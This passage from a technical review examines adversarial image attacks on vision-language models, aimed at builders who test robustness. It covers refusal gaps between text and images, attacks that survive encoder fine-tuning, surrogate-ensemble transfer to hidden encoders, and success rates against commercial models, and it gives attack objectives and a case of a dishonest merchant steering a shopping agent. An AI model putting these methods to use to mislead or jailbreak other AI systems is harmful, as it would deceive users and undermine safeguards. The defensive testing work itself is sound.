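The explanation fits end-to-end jailbreaks better than it fits encoder-only attacks. Someone who uploads an altered picture does not add δ to the second network's representation. That network computes its own representation from the pixels. If the altered picture changes the first representation by Δ, it changes the second by Q⁻¹Δ, and the output changes by

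(Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹Δ) = w · Δ

which is the same as before. Two products with the same frozen encoder can therefore have completely different representations after their projectors and still both misread the picture. What they need to share is the encoder and the ability to interpret the target picture.

By the same calculation, Schaeffer and colleagues' pictures would also have transferred between two models that computed the same function, but real models compute different functions. Their outputs are probably fairly similar for embeddings of ordinary pictures and much less similar for the unusual embeddings that an end-to-end attack can produce. So whether the altered picture's embedding is close to that of a real picture may matter more for transfer than whether the attack is classed as an attack on data or on representations.

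Gupta and colleagues did not test an encoder-only attack, and they studied only models that join a separate encoder to a language model through a projector. They acknowledge that others have transferred images made to produce one particular output, as Hu and colleagues did against GPT-4o, and that it is unclear which feature of those attacks allowed the images to transfer. Their work is good evidence that general jailbreak images are hard to transfer, but it gives a company with a public encoder no reason to expect its model to read images correctly.

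### Why safety training on text can miss a picture

Once a model has read the hidden content, the remaining protection is refusal. In an initial test, Xiao and colleagues found that a model responded safely 98.3 per cent of the time when the harmful part of a request was in the text, but only 53.3 per cent when it was in the picture.

*Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) gave an early explanation. It found that refusals began in particular layers of the language model, where the model attended strongly to harmful words. In a vision-language model, image tokens with the same meaning as those words can have quite different internal values, so they may not trigger a refusal. Xiao and colleagues' measurements are consistent with this. Harmful words received about 16 per cent of the model's attention to the text, while harmful parts of a picture received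 about 3 per cent of its attention to the image. The comparison is rough because a picture usually contains many more tokens than a short request.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, searched ten open models for neurons that cause refusals. For text they found an average of 88 per model, less than 0.01 per cent of the total, and disabling them lowered the refusal rate by 9 to 33 percentage points. For pictures they found zero to nine per model, and disabling these had no consistent effect. The response to harmful pictures seems to be spread across many more parts of the network.

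Li and colleagues also paired harmful images with a neutral request to list the steps of the activity shown. The models refused 10 to 93 per cent of requests with ordinary harmful pictures and 61 to 100 per cent of those with pictures of harmful text. InternVL3.5-8B, for instance, refused 57.8 per cent of the former and 89.2 per cent of the latter. A model that can read the words in a picture seems to apply some of what it learned from text. In Shayegani and colleagues' tests, pictures of words and pictures of objects worked about equally well as attacks, but against these newer models an attacker would probably do better with a picture of the object.

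Even a blank image can change whether a model refuses a request. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) attached a plain white image to 1,319 harmless requests and 655 harmful ones in *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*. They tested 17 open models in 22 settings, counting a model twice if its reasoning mode could be turned on or off. The image made models stricter in ten settings and looser in seven. One version of LLaVA-1.5 refused 61.8 per cent of the harmful requests without the image and 29.3 per cent with it. Qwen3-VL-2B became stricter, and its refusals of harmless requests rose from 40.0 to 74.1 per cent.

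Zhang, Feng and colleagues say this disproves Li and colleagues' conclusion that refusal depends primarily on the text rather than the image, but the disagreement is narrower than that. Li and colleagues found that replacing one picture with another usually mattered less than changing the request, while the blank-image study found that having any picture can shift the refusal threshold. In Li and colleagues' own results, for example, Qwen3-VL-2B refused 85.6 per cent of directly harmful requests without an image and 95.6 per cent with a blank one.

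*Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) suggests how a picture without harmful content could have this effect. Researchers can find a direction in a model's internal values that separates refused from accepted text. Safe and unsafe pictures both had large components along this direction, because all pictures shared a part that happened to align with it. Subtracting the shared part made the direction more useful for telling dangerous pictures from safe ones. Xiao and colleagues increased refusals of dangerous pictures by adding a signal derived from harmful text. Text training can therefore help with images, but not reliably by itself.

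### Closed models since 2025

Recent closed models refuse harmful requests in images much more consistently than these open ones. *MUSE* (2026) sent 200 harmful requests to several models in different formats. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 93 per cent as text and 96 per cent as images, and Gemini 3 Flash refused 92 and 96 per cent. GPT-4o's refusal rate fell from 96 per cent with text to 71 per cent with images. However, none of its valid answers fully complied, and some replies not counted as refusals failed to address the request. In *UniSAFE* (2026), attacks on GPT-5 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time when the task called for a text answer, but more often when it called for an image.

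OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model is significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, but this claim is about jailbreaks in general, not image attacks specifically. *Multi-Faceted Attack* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a 52.8 per cent success rate on commercial models, but the attack combines text and image methods, so the figure does not show how much the vision encoder contributed.

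These results concern the second probability in the formula. If a model refuses 96 per cent of harmful requests that arrive as pictures, disguising the picture should not by itself lower that figure. But a refusal rate for one set of pictures may not hold for requests divided between text and image, where neither part looks harmful alone. A high refusal rate also does not show how often a model gives harmless but false descriptions, which it has no reason to refuse.

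### Testing for both failures

A builder can tell a misread image from a harmful answer by keeping the written request the same and changing only the picture. The test needs four conditions: no image, a blank image, the plain target picture, and an ordinary picture altered to match the target's embedding. The blank image shows how much of any change comes from attaching an image at all. The request should be harmless without the target picture, and evaluators should take the harmful pictures from an established safety benchmark.

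To measure how often the model reads the hidden content, the builder asks it to describe the altered picture in a separate conversation. Evaluators then judge whether the answers to the original request contain usable harmful content. If they instead counted every answer without a refusal phrase as a jailbreak, they would also count nonsense and misreadings.

Suppose the model gives a harmful answer to 5 per cent of requests with the plain target picture, and reads the hidden content in 80 per cent of the altered pictures. If the alteration only makes the model read the altered picture as the target, about 0.80 × 5 = 4 per cent of the altered pictures should lead to harmful answers. A much higher rate would suggest that the alteration also weakens refusals, and the builder would need to find out how. If the plain picture already produces harmful answers half the time, the urgent problem is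 the refusal training, and switching to a secret encoder would not fix it.

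## Testing a public encoder that was privately fine-tuned

Many builders train a public encoder further, as the makers of Gemma 3 and Kimi K2.5 did with SigLIP. Keeping the resulting version secret helps only if adversarial images computed on the public encoder fail on the private one.

### How far fine-tuning can move an attack

Let f be the public encoder and g the private version. In a targeted attack, the attacker uses f to make an image x′ whose embedding is close to that of a chosen picture z. Suppose fine-tuning moves the embedding of each of these two images by at most η:

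‖g(x′) − f(x′)‖ ≤ η and ‖g(z) − f(z)‖ ≤ η

One can travel from g(x′) to g(z) by way of f(x′) and f(z), and the direct distance is never longer than this detour. So

‖g(x′) − g(z)‖ ≤ η + ‖f(x′) − f(z)‖ + η = ‖f(x′) − f(z)‖ + 2η

By the same reasoning, fine-tuning can shrink a distance by at most 2η. This second limit is the relevant one for untargeted attacks.

Suppose the embeddings of unrelated photographs are usually about 10 apart, and the attacker has brought x′ to within 1 of z. If η is 0.5, the distance in the private encoder is at most 2, so the two images still have similar embeddings. If η is 4, the distance could be anywhere from zero to 9, which is nearly that of unrelated photographs, so neither the attacker nor the builder can tell from the bound whether the attack works.

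The four-pixel toy encoder from the discussion of frozen encoders shows how a large η can lead to either result. It gave the altered grey image x′ the same embedding as the light-and-dark picture z because its outputs didn't depend on the overall brightness of each half. Fine-tuning might make them depend on brightness, by adding c(x₁ + x₂ − 1) to the first output and c(x₃ + x₄ − 1) to the second, or it might only reverse the sign of both outputs.

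| Change from fine-tuning | g(z) | g(x′) | η | Distance between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0.4, −0.4) | (0.4, −0.4) | 0 | 0 |
| Uses brightness a little, c = 0.1 | (0.476, −0.476) | (0.4, −0.4) | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Uses brightness fully, c = 1 | (1.16, −1.16) | (0.4, −0.4) | 1.07 | 1.07 |
| Reverses both signs | (−0.4, 0.4) | (−0.4, 0.4) | 1.13 | 0 |

With c = 1, the altered image is closer to plain grey (0.57 away) than to z, so the attack has probably failed. Reversing the signs moves the embeddings slightly further, but moves both in the same way. The company would train its projector to fit the new signs, and the attack would work exactly as before. Protection therefore depends on how differently fine-tuning moves the two images' embeddings, so a large η does not guarantee it.

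A builder who estimates η from ordinary photographs may also get it wrong. Fine-tuning could leave the embeddings of those photographs almost unchanged and still move the embeddings of adversarial images, which probably never appeared in the training data.

### Classifiers built from a public teacher

Researchers studied this kind of inheritance in image classifiers before vision-language models existed. *With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2018) considers developers who copy a public "teacher" network, add a new final layer and train the resulting "student" on their own pictures, either freezing the copied layers or training some or all of them further. The attacker has the teacher's weights but not the student's, and alters an image until its values at a chosen layer of the teacher match those of a target picture.

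They built four students and made 1,000 targeted attack attempts on each. They trained each student with the method that had given the best accuracy for its task.

| Student's task | Layers left frozen | Targeted success | Untargeted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising faces | 15 of 16 | 92.6% | 100% |
| Recognising irises | 15 of 16 | 95.9% | 100% |
| Reading traffic signs | 10 of 16 | 43.7% | 95.4% |
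| Identifying flowers | 0 of 50 | 1.1% | 37.3% |

Fine-tuning the whole network seems to have stopped the targeted attack almost entirely. But the students also differed in their tasks, their perturbation budgets and, for flowers, the teacher's architecture, so the table does not isolate the effect of fine-tuning. The traffic-sign student provides better evidence, because the attack on it worked best when matching the tenth layer, the last frozen one, and was weaker when matching deeper layers, which the student had retrained.

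Full fine-tuning raised the flower classifier's accuracy from 44 to 96 per cent but lowered the face classifier's accuracy from 99 to 76 per cent. The face classifier had only 90 training pictures per person. A company with a large collection of images and captions has more freedom to retrain its encoder.

Fine-tuning also hid which teacher a student came from. Wang and colleagues could identify the teacher by sending a student a few specially made images, and could tell two releases of the same teacher apart. The method worked when only the last layer was new, but it failed on the traffic-sign and flower students. Fine-tuning an encoder may therefore make it harder for outsiders to find out which public encoder to attack.

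### Attacks designed without knowing the task

The 2018 attack worked best when the attacker knew which layers the developer had frozen. In *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples*, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2023) assumed an attacker who knows much less. This attacker has the public encoder but doesn't know what the product does or what data its developer used. Their attack, AdvEncoder, trains a generator to produce a single perturbation that can disrupt any picture it is added to. The perturbation pushes embeddings away from their original values and alters the images' fine texture, which classifiers rely on heavily.

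They tested encoders made with 14 training methods, at a perturbation budget of 10/255. The attack's average success rate across several tasks ranged from 61 to 88 per cent, depending on the encoder. They also fully fine-tuned one type of encoder on four image datasets, and the attack remained effective. These attacks were untargeted, which the 2018 results suggest makes them more likely to survive fine-tuning.

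In May 2026, Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack*, reported that targeted attacks could survive it too. Their generator makes a separate perturbation for each picture and learns by minimising

2‖f(x′) − f(z)‖ + ‖x′ − x‖

where z is the target picture. The first term brings the embeddings together and the second keeps the change to the picture small. An attempt succeeds if the classifier puts x′ in the same class as z.

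The fine-tuning test used six public encoders, trained further together with new classifiers on STL10, a collection of photographs in ten classes. Images computed on the original encoders succeeded more than 99 per cent of the time on five of the fine-tuned versions and 84.3 per cent on the sixth, ReSSL. The rate for ReSSL when frozen was 99.6 per cent, so fine-tuning gave some protection in that case and almost none in the others.

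Lei and colleagues think the attack survived because the encoders had nearly finished learning and fine-tuning changed them little. That would mean a small η, but they did not report how far the embeddings moved. The test was also fairly easy for the attacker, because the encoders were small and a ten-class classifier picks the target's class by chance about a tenth of the time. The paper does not give the perturbation budget. The fine-tuning test left out W-MSE and MoCo v3, the two encoders on which the attack worked least well when they were frozen. In a separate test, the attack succeeded 89 to almost 100 per cent of the time on classifiers built on CLIP, but these were not vision-language models.

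### Attackers can prepare for fine-tuning

An attack that works poorly on a fine-tuned encoder may only need a better design. In *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on SAM and Its Downstream Models*, Xia, Yang and colleagues (2024) studied adapted versions of the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a public model from Meta that outlines objects in pictures. Other developers had fine-tuned it to find shadows, camouflaged objects, and organs in medical scans. These developers had fully retrained its final stage but changed its encoder only by adding small trained components.

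An attacker who follows the gradient of the public encoder will drift away from the best direction for the private one, because fine-tuning has changed the gradient at every layer. To make the attack less sensitive to this, Xia and colleagues divided the encoder into m successive parts and maximised

‖ Δₘ + (1/(m − 1)) Σᵢ rᵢΔᵢ ‖

Here Δₘ is the change that the perturbation causes in the final embedding, Δᵢ is the change in the output of an earlier part, and rᵢ is random noise that stands in for the unknown effects of fine-tuning. Each attack also started from a perturbation that worked on many ordinary pictures.

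The Dice score measures how well the medical model's outlines overlap the correct ones, on a scale of 0 to 100. At a budget of 10/255, an ordinary attack on the public encoder lowered the score from 81.9 to 40.8, while the new attack lowered it to 5.2. With the noise but without the special starting point, the new attack still lowered the score to 6.3, so most of the improvement came from the noise. A builder who tried only the ordinary attack would have concluded that fine-tuning preserved half of the model's performance.

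On one set of camouflage pictures, the ordinary attack worked about as well as the new one. It reduced a score for the structure of the outlines from 0.883 to 0.372, and the new attack reduced it to 0.360. Camouflage pictures, unlike medical scans, are natural photographs like those SAM learned from. Xia and colleagues also found that the ordinary attack moved the embeddings of camouflage pictures nearly as far in the private encoder as in the public one, but moved those of medical scans and shadows much less in the private encoder. Fine-tuning for a task close to the original one therefore seems to offer less protection.

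*SAM Encoder Breach by Adversarial Simplicial Complex Triggers Downstream Model Failures* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extended these tests to downstream models whose developers had retrained every weight of the encoder. Its attack searches for a region of harmful perturbations, because fine-tuning might disturb any single point. The paper reports an improvement of up to 12.7 per cent over earlier attacks across original, partly adapted and fully fine-tuned encoders.

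### A comparison using brain signals

*SW-ProxyCE* (Cong, Liu and Wu, 2026) compares frozen and fine-tuned encoders more clearly, though in a different field. It studies public encoders for electroencephalography (EEG), the recording of electrical activity from the scalp. Developers use these encoders to build systems that detect seizures, recognise emotions or identify which movement a person is imagining. For each combination of task and encoder, the researchers built one system with a frozen encoder and a new classifier, and another in which they fine-tuned the whole system.

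The attacker has the public encoder and 20 labelled recordings for each class, but cannot query the private system. The attack rescales the recordings' embeddings to reduce the effect of random variation between recordings, then averages them within each class. It then changes a new recording in one step to make its embedding less similar to the average for its own class and more similar to the averages for the other classes.

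Full fine-tuning prevented about half of the attack's damage. On average across three general-purpose encoders, the attack lowered balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each class) by 31.8 percentage points when the encoder was frozen and by 14.0 after full fine-tuning. It overturned 59.9 per cent of initially correct answers when the encoder was frozen and 27.5 per cent after fine-tuning.

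The averages cover large differences between encoders. In one test of imagined movements, fine-tuning reduced the attack's success rate from 97 to 14 per cent on CBraMod, but only from 96 to 91 per cent on LaBraM. The averages also exclude a fourth encoder, MIRepNet, whose developers had trained it specifically for imagined movements. Fine-tuning did not protect it. In two tests, the attack lowered accuracy by 44 and 48 points with the encoder frozen, and by 49 and 60 points after fine-tuning. Cong and colleagues suggest that MIRepNet's specialised training gave the attacker more relevant information. As with SAM, the attack transferred best where the public encoder's original training was close to the private task.

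The percentages do not apply to images, because a perturbation budget for EEG signals has no equivalent in pixels, and an attacker who wants a vision-language model to describe a chosen picture has no short list of classes to work with. The general reasoning still applies, since it depends only on how much of the public encoder's behaviour remains after fine-tuning. The results also suggest that builders should test their own encoders, because even encoders fine-tuned for the same task differed so much.

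### Fine-tuning to break the inheritance

Developers in these studies fine-tuned their encoders to improve accuracy, and any protection was a side effect. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024) tried to produce the protection deliberately in *Securely Fine-tuning Pre-trained Encoders Against Adversarial Examples*. Several of them had also worked on AdvEncoder. Their method, Gen-AF, has two stages.

In the first stage, the developer alters the training pictures adversarially and trains the encoder and classifier to label them correctly. The encoder learns at a fiftieth of the classifier's rate, so that it does not forget what it knew. The method minimises

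E + 20R

where E is the classification error on the altered pictures. R measures how much the alterations change the pattern of similarities among the pictures in a batch. If two photographs of cats have similar embeddings, for example, their altered versions should too.

In the second stage, the developer disturbs the weights of one layer at a time and measures how much worse the model becomes on altered pictures. The developer then freezes all but the 20% of layers that matter least for robustness and gives those layers ordinary training on unaltered pictures. This is meant to recover accuracy lost in the first stage.

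Zhou and colleagues tested ten types of encoder on six image datasets against five attacks, including AdvEncoder. In one comparison on STL10, a classifier reached 62.8 per cent accuracy with ordinary training and 68.7 per cent with Gen-AF. Under attack, the Gen-AF version scored between 62.3 and 68.7 per cent. TRADES, an established form of adversarial training, resisted the attacks equally well but scored only about 51 per cent with or without them. Each pass through the training data took 21 seconds with Gen-AF and 61 seconds with TRADES.

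The gains were uneven. With the BYOL encoder, Gen-AF lowered accuracy on unaltered STL10 pictures from 83.2 to 60.6 per cent. With the NNCLR encoder, a classifier that scored 84.4 per cent on unaltered pictures from a different collection fell to 14.2 per cent under one of the five attacks. A builder who adopted Gen-AF would have to check its own encoder's accuracy on both unaltered and attacked pictures.

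These experiments also don't separate two possible reasons for the protection. Gen-AF makes the private encoder different from the public one, which helps only while the private weights stay secret. It also trains the encoder to resist perturbations, which could help even if the weights leaked. Telling these apart would require computing the attack on the fine-tuned weights. The five attacks in the main experiments each used the same perturbation on every picture, which is weaker than designing one for each picture, and none was designed to counter Gen-AF.

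An attacker who knew about Gen-AF could download the public encoder, apply the method to it using other pictures, and attack the result, which might resemble the private encoder much more closely than the public one does. The attacker could also try adding noise, as Xia and colleagues did in their attack. The later tests by Xia, Lei and their colleagues used encoders with other kinds of fine-tuning, so their success does not show that Gen-AF fails. Until Gen-AF has withstood attacks designed for it, a builder should treat its published results as an upper estimate of the protection.

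### What a builder should compare

These experiments used classifiers, EEG systems, or models that outline objects, so they do not measure how often an attack on a public encoder survives fine-tuning in a vision-language model. Schaeffer and colleagues' work on jailbreaks across versions of a model does not measure this either, because they kept the vision encoder frozen. Fine-tuning on ordinary photographs and captions keeps an encoder close to what CLIP and SigLIP originally learned, so the SAM and EEG results give some reason to expect attacks to survive it. Whether attacks survive training on trillions of tokens, as for Kimi K2.5, is much harder to predict.

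To measure the effect, the builder should compute a set of adversarial images on the public encoder and use the same images in three places.

For a targeted attack, the builder first checks how many altered images have embeddings in the public encoder that are closer to the target than to the original photograph. If few do, the attack was too weak to reveal anything about fine-tuning. Next, the builder runs the same check in the private encoder, on the embeddings that feed the projector. Comparing distances within one encoder avoids the problem with reversed signs in the toy example, since a change that moves all embeddings in the same way does not affect the result. Qin and colleagues also measured how far apart the two encoders place the same attack image, which estimates η for attack images. Finally, the builder gives the images to the complete product and scores its answers.

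Suppose 450 of 500 images pass the check in the public encoder, 300 of those also pass in the private one, and 240 of those 300 make the product describe the target. Fine-tuning has stopped a third of the attacks that worked on the public encoder, and the projector and language model have stopped a fifth of the rest. If most images had passed in both encoders and failed only in the product, the builder could not attribute the protection to fine-tuning.

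To find out what secrecy contributes, the builder also needs A_enc, here the success rate of the best attack computed on the private encoder, with the same photographs and budget. If A_pub is the rate for the best attack computed on the public encoder, the protection from keeping the fine-tuned weights secret is

A_enc − A_pub

If these rates are 80 and 65 per cent, secrecy prevents 15 percentage points of successful attacks, and a leak would remove that protection.

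Some of the attacks on the public encoder should anticipate fine-tuning. Besides adding noise as Xia and colleagues did, the builder can fine-tune several copies of the public encoder on public data, as an attacker might, and compute images that work on all of them. Otherwise A_pub may be too low, and the builder will overestimate how much its secret protects the model.

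## Testing a model whose encoder is undisclosed

If a company trained its own encoder and never released it, an attacker has neither the encoder nor any public weights it started from, and has to rely on surrogates. Secrecy is most likely to protect a model in this case. Outsiders usually cannot distinguish such a product from one that uses a public encoder without disclosing it, so the results for commercial models below may include both kinds.

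### Two conditions for a transferred attack

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding-Driven Attack*, divide the attacker's problem into two conditions. The perturbation δ, computed on a surrogate, must first change the output of the hidden encoder f. They call this cross-encoder transferability. The changed output must then pass through the projector and the language model and alter the answer, which they call encoder-to-model transferability. In the notation used so far, an attack on a correct answer y succeeds if

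L(M(f(x + δ)), t) ≠ y

If the answer changes only when δ misleads the hidden encoder, the chance of success is

P(δ misleads f) × P(the answer changes, given that δ misleads f)

Hiding the encoder lowers the first probability. The second depends on the projector and language model, as it does when the encoder is public.

The second condition can make a large difference by itself. LLaVA-1.5 and OpenFlamingo both use CLIP ViT-L/14. When Zhang, Bai and colleagues used that encoder to compute adversarial images with a budget of 8/255, OpenFlamingo's captions were wrong 99.8 per cent of the time and LLaVA's 55.4 per cent. Some of this difference has other causes. OpenFlamingo is a weaker model and misclassified 54 per cent of simple test pictures without any attack, compared with 7 per cent for LLaVA. LLaVA-1.5 also uses the 336-pixel version of CLIP, whose weights differ slightly from the standard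 version's, so the surrogate may not have matched its encoder exactly.

### What a mismatch costs the attacker

Zhang, Bai and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that a mismatch matters. They tested an untargeted attack on LLaVA-1.5, varying only the surrogate.

| Surrogate encoder | Wrong captions from LLaVA-1.5 |
|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 55.4% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, a smaller version | 36.6% |
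| SigLIP | 34.2% |
| DINOv2 | 19.6% |

The images computed on CLIP ViT-L/14 were also less effective against models with other encoders. They succeeded 39.0 per cent of the time on Qwen2.5-VL, 41.2 per cent on InternVL3 and 33.2 per cent on Kimi-VL.

These percentages probably understate the effect of the mismatch, because they include ordinary captioning mistakes. A judge model checked whether each caption could reasonably describe the original photograph, and every "no" counted as a success for the attack. Zhang, Bai and colleagues do not report how often the judge rejected captions of unaltered photographs, but one of the older attacks they tested allows a rough estimate. It "succeeded" on LLaVA 17.6 per cent of the time, although the resulting captions matched the photographs as well as captions of unaltered ones did (an average CLIP similarity of 0.3153, against 0.3151). If about 17.6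 per cent of captions would have failed anyway, the real effect was about 38 percentage points with CLIP ViT-L/14, 17 with SigLIP and 2 with DINOv2. By this estimate, switching from CLIP to SigLIP removed more than half of the effect, and DINOv2 was nearly useless as a surrogate.

The budget also needs care. In this attack, 8/255 is the average limit per pixel, not the maximum. The attacker spreads a fifth of the budget evenly over the picture and concentrates the rest on the regions that a caption of the picture refers to. If those regions covered a quarter of the picture, each pixel there could change by

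0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 8 × 4 ≈ 27 levels out of 255

and each pixel elsewhere by fewer than 2. With the usual limit of 8/255 on every pixel, the success rates were 48.8 per cent on LLaVA, 31.2 on Qwen2.5-VL and 35.4 on InternVL3.

A smaller experiment from April 2026 points to the same conclusion. In *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish*, Qian and Kang (2026) studied AI agents that shop from screenshots. A dishonest merchant alters a product picture so that an agent told to buy the cheapest item picks an expensive one. The attack succeeded 82 per cent of the time with a CLIP encoder, 52 per cent with EVA-CLIP, 45 per cent with SigLIP and 39 per cent with InternViT, the encoder family of the InternVL models. In their main test, the agent chose the expensive item in 4 per cent of cases with unaltered pictures and 7 per cent with random noise, so few of these successes were accidents. Qian and Kang call the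 comparison between encoders preliminary. They also used whole vision-language models to compute the altered images and assumed that the merchant knew the screen layout, so their attack was not encoder-only.

### Several surrogates and varied inputs

Attackers can make up for much of the mismatch by combining several surrogates, as Hu and colleagues did against GPT-4o. A simple model shows why this works. Suppose that the direction in which one must change a picture to mislead an encoder has two parts. One part, of length 1, is common to all encoders. The other, of length 3, is peculiar to each encoder and at right angles to everything else. An attacker who averages the directions of m surrogates keeps the common part and shrinks the peculiar parts, which point in different directions. For a small step of fixed length, the effect on the hidden encoder, as a fraction of what the attacker could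 achieve with that encoder's own weights, is

1 / ( √(1 + 9) × √(1 + 9/m) )

This value is 0.10 for one surrogate and 0.19 for five, and it never exceeds 0.32, however many the attacker adds. The numbers are invented, but the pattern explains why a second or third surrogate helps so much and why attacks through surrogates need larger budgets than attacks on the exact encoder. Three versions of CLIP are also probably less useful than three unrelated encoders, unless the hidden encoder resembles CLIP.

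Attackers also randomly resize, crop or recolour the image at each step before calculating the gradient. The perturbation then has to work on many versions of the image, which makes it less dependent on one encoder and on one product's preprocessing.

Zhang, Bai and colleagues used both techniques against commercial models. With one surrogate and no variation, their attack succeeded 16.6 per cent of the time on GPT-4o and 12.4 per cent on Gemini 2.0 Flash. With three versions of CLIP and varied inputs, the rates were 80.0 and 66.8 per cent, and the attack succeeded 81.7 per cent of the time on the newer GPT-5.4. They do not restate the budget for the second test, but a larger one could not explain most of the increase, because the single-surrogate attack reached only about 20 per cent on GPT-4o and Gemini even at 16/255.

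Qian and Kang saw a similar but smaller improvement. Adding a second surrogate raised their success rate from 13 to 41 per cent on GPT-4o, from 11 to 39 per cent on Gemini 1.5 Pro, and from 9 to 35 per cent on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Neither technique is new. Researchers combined surrogates to attack Google's Bard in 2023, and the title of the 2025 paper that introduced M-Attack reports success rates above 90 per cent on GPT-4o and other OpenAI models. Such results go out of date quickly. Wang, Ma and colleagues reran M-Attack for *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) and measured success rates of 68.1 per cent on GPT-4o but only 23.0 per cent on GPT-5.4. (MLLMs are multimodal large language models, here vision-language models.) The team's own PRAF-Attack succeeded 60.8 per cent of the time on GPT-5.4 with the same budget,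 so M-Attack's lower rate does not show that OpenAI had largely fixed the problem.

### Attacks on commercial models in 2026

Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) report the largest set of results on recent products in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*. For their targeted attack, IAU-FOA, they paired 1,000 photographs with 1,000 target pictures. They computed the altered images with a perturbation budget of 16/255 on five surrogates: DINOv2, three versions of CLIP, and InternVL3-1B, a small open vision-language model.

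For each surrogate, the attack minimises

(1 − cos(g(x′), g(z))) + 2 Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ (1 − cos(aᵢ, bⱼ))

where x′ is the altered image and z the target. The first term compares their summary embeddings, g(x′) and g(z). For the second, the attack sorts the patch tokens of each image into ten groups, whose averages are aᵢ for the altered image and bⱼ for the target. Pᵢⱼ is the weight given to matching group i with group j. Groups that have no good counterpart in the other picture receive less weight, because forcing them to match could exploit a coincidence in one surrogate. The attack repeats the calculation for brighter, darker and recoloured copies of the image, and favours the surrogates on which the match is improving fastest.

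The table gives the success rates on commercial models, together with those of MPCAttack, the strongest earlier attack on average. Jia and colleagues tested the last five models in August 2026.

| Model | MPCAttack | IAU-FOA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 39.0% | 67.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.3% | 69.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62.1% | 74.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 72.4% | 82.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 67.5% | 78.9% |
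| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 67.3% | 77.6% |
| **Average of these six** | **58.9%** | **75.0%** |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 25.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.9% | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 31.5% | 61.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 71.3% | 81.2% |
| **Average of these five** | **45.2%** | **66.7%** |

The researchers sent these images without any cleaning step, and such a step would have lowered the success rates. A success means only that the model described the wrong picture. General jailbreak images transfer far less well.

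Secrecy did not prevent the attack on any of the eleven models. Even GPT-5.6 Luna, the most resistant, described the attacker's picture more than half the time. If OpenAI had tested Luna only with MPCAttack, it would have measured less than half the newer attack's success rate.

The lower average for the newer models partly reflects which models Jia and colleagues chose. OpenAI's models were the hardest to attack in both groups, and they made up three of the five newer models but only two of the first six. Giving the three companies equal weight would raise the newer average from 66.7 to 71.9 per cent. The companies also show no consistent trend, since Gemini 3.7 Flash was slightly easier to attack than Gemini 3.5 Flash, while Claude Opus 5 was somewhat harder than Opus 4.8. The tests do not cover any model released after August 2026.

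Running more steps on the surrogates did not always help. In a test with 100 pairs of pictures, the average success rate on the first six models rose from 69.5 per cent after 100 steps to 85.5 per cent after 300, then fell slightly to 84.5 per cent after 500. Extra steps on surrogates may only fit the image more closely to the wrong encoders, whereas someone with the exact encoder can usually keep improving the match to it.

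### The gap between open and commercial models

Jia and colleagues ran the same attacks on six open models, using the same pairs of pictures. IAU-FOA succeeded 86.3 per cent of the time on average, ranging from 82.1 per cent on Qwen2.5-VL-7B to 91.0 per cent on InternVL3-14B. The table subtracts the commercial average from the open one for five attacks, ordered from weakest to strongest. The difference is not necessarily the protection that comes from secrecy. A dash means that Jia and colleagues did not test the attack on the newer models.

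| Attack | Open | First six commercial | Gap in points | Newer five | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 59.2% | 34.8% | 24.4 | – | – |
| FOA | 63.4% | 39.7% | 23.7 | – | – |
| M-Attack-v2 | 74.7% | 53.7% | 21.0 | 41.7% | 33.0 |
| MPCAttack | 78.5% | 58.9% | 19.6 | 45.2% | 33.3 |
| IAU-FOA | 86.3% | 75.0% | 11.3 | 66.7% | 19.6 |

As attacks improved, the gap for the first six commercial models fell from 24.4 to 11.3 points, without any of these companies having to reveal anything. A small gap can also result from a weak attack. The older method COA has a gap of only 0.1 points because it failed on almost every model in both groups.

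The gap does not measure how much secrecy protects a model, mainly because the attacks made little use of the open models' openness. Anyone can download Qwen2.5-VL's encoder, but Jia and colleagues computed their images on surrogates instead, as they did for GPT-5.5. The encoders of the open and closed models were therefore all effectively hidden, and the two groups also differ in size, training data, image resolution and much else. Claude Opus 4.8, at 82.2 per cent, was about as easy to attack in this way as the open Qwen2.5-VL-72B, at 82.3.

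One surrogate, InternVL3-1B, belongs to the same family as two of the open targets, InternVL3-14B and InternVL3-78B. Excluding those two targets lowers the open average for IAU-FOA to 84.9 per cent and the gap to 9.9 points. For M-Attack, excluding them raises the gap to 26.5 points, because M-Attack worked less well on InternVL3-78B than on any other open model. The family connection therefore makes the gap harder to interpret but does not explain it.

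To measure what secrecy contributes, one has to attack the same model with and without its own encoder, as in the test for a fine-tuned one. If A_sur is the success rate of the best attack computed only on public encoders, the protection from hiding the encoder is

A_enc − A_sur

where A_enc is again the rate for the best attack on the product's own encoder, which only the company can measure. Zhang, Bai and colleagues' test on LLaVA gives an idea of the calculation. With CLIP ViT-L/14 standing in for the actual encoder and SigLIP as the only surrogate, the difference is 55.4 − 34.2 = 21.2 points. A company that stopped there would probably overestimate its protection, since a real attacker would add more surrogates.

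The company can also tell which of the two conditions stopped an attack. If the private encoder still places the altered image closer to the original photograph than to the target, the attack did not transfer to that encoder. If it places the image closer to the target but the product still describes the original, the later parts of the model blocked the attack, and they might do so even if the encoder leaked.

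### How scoring changes the result

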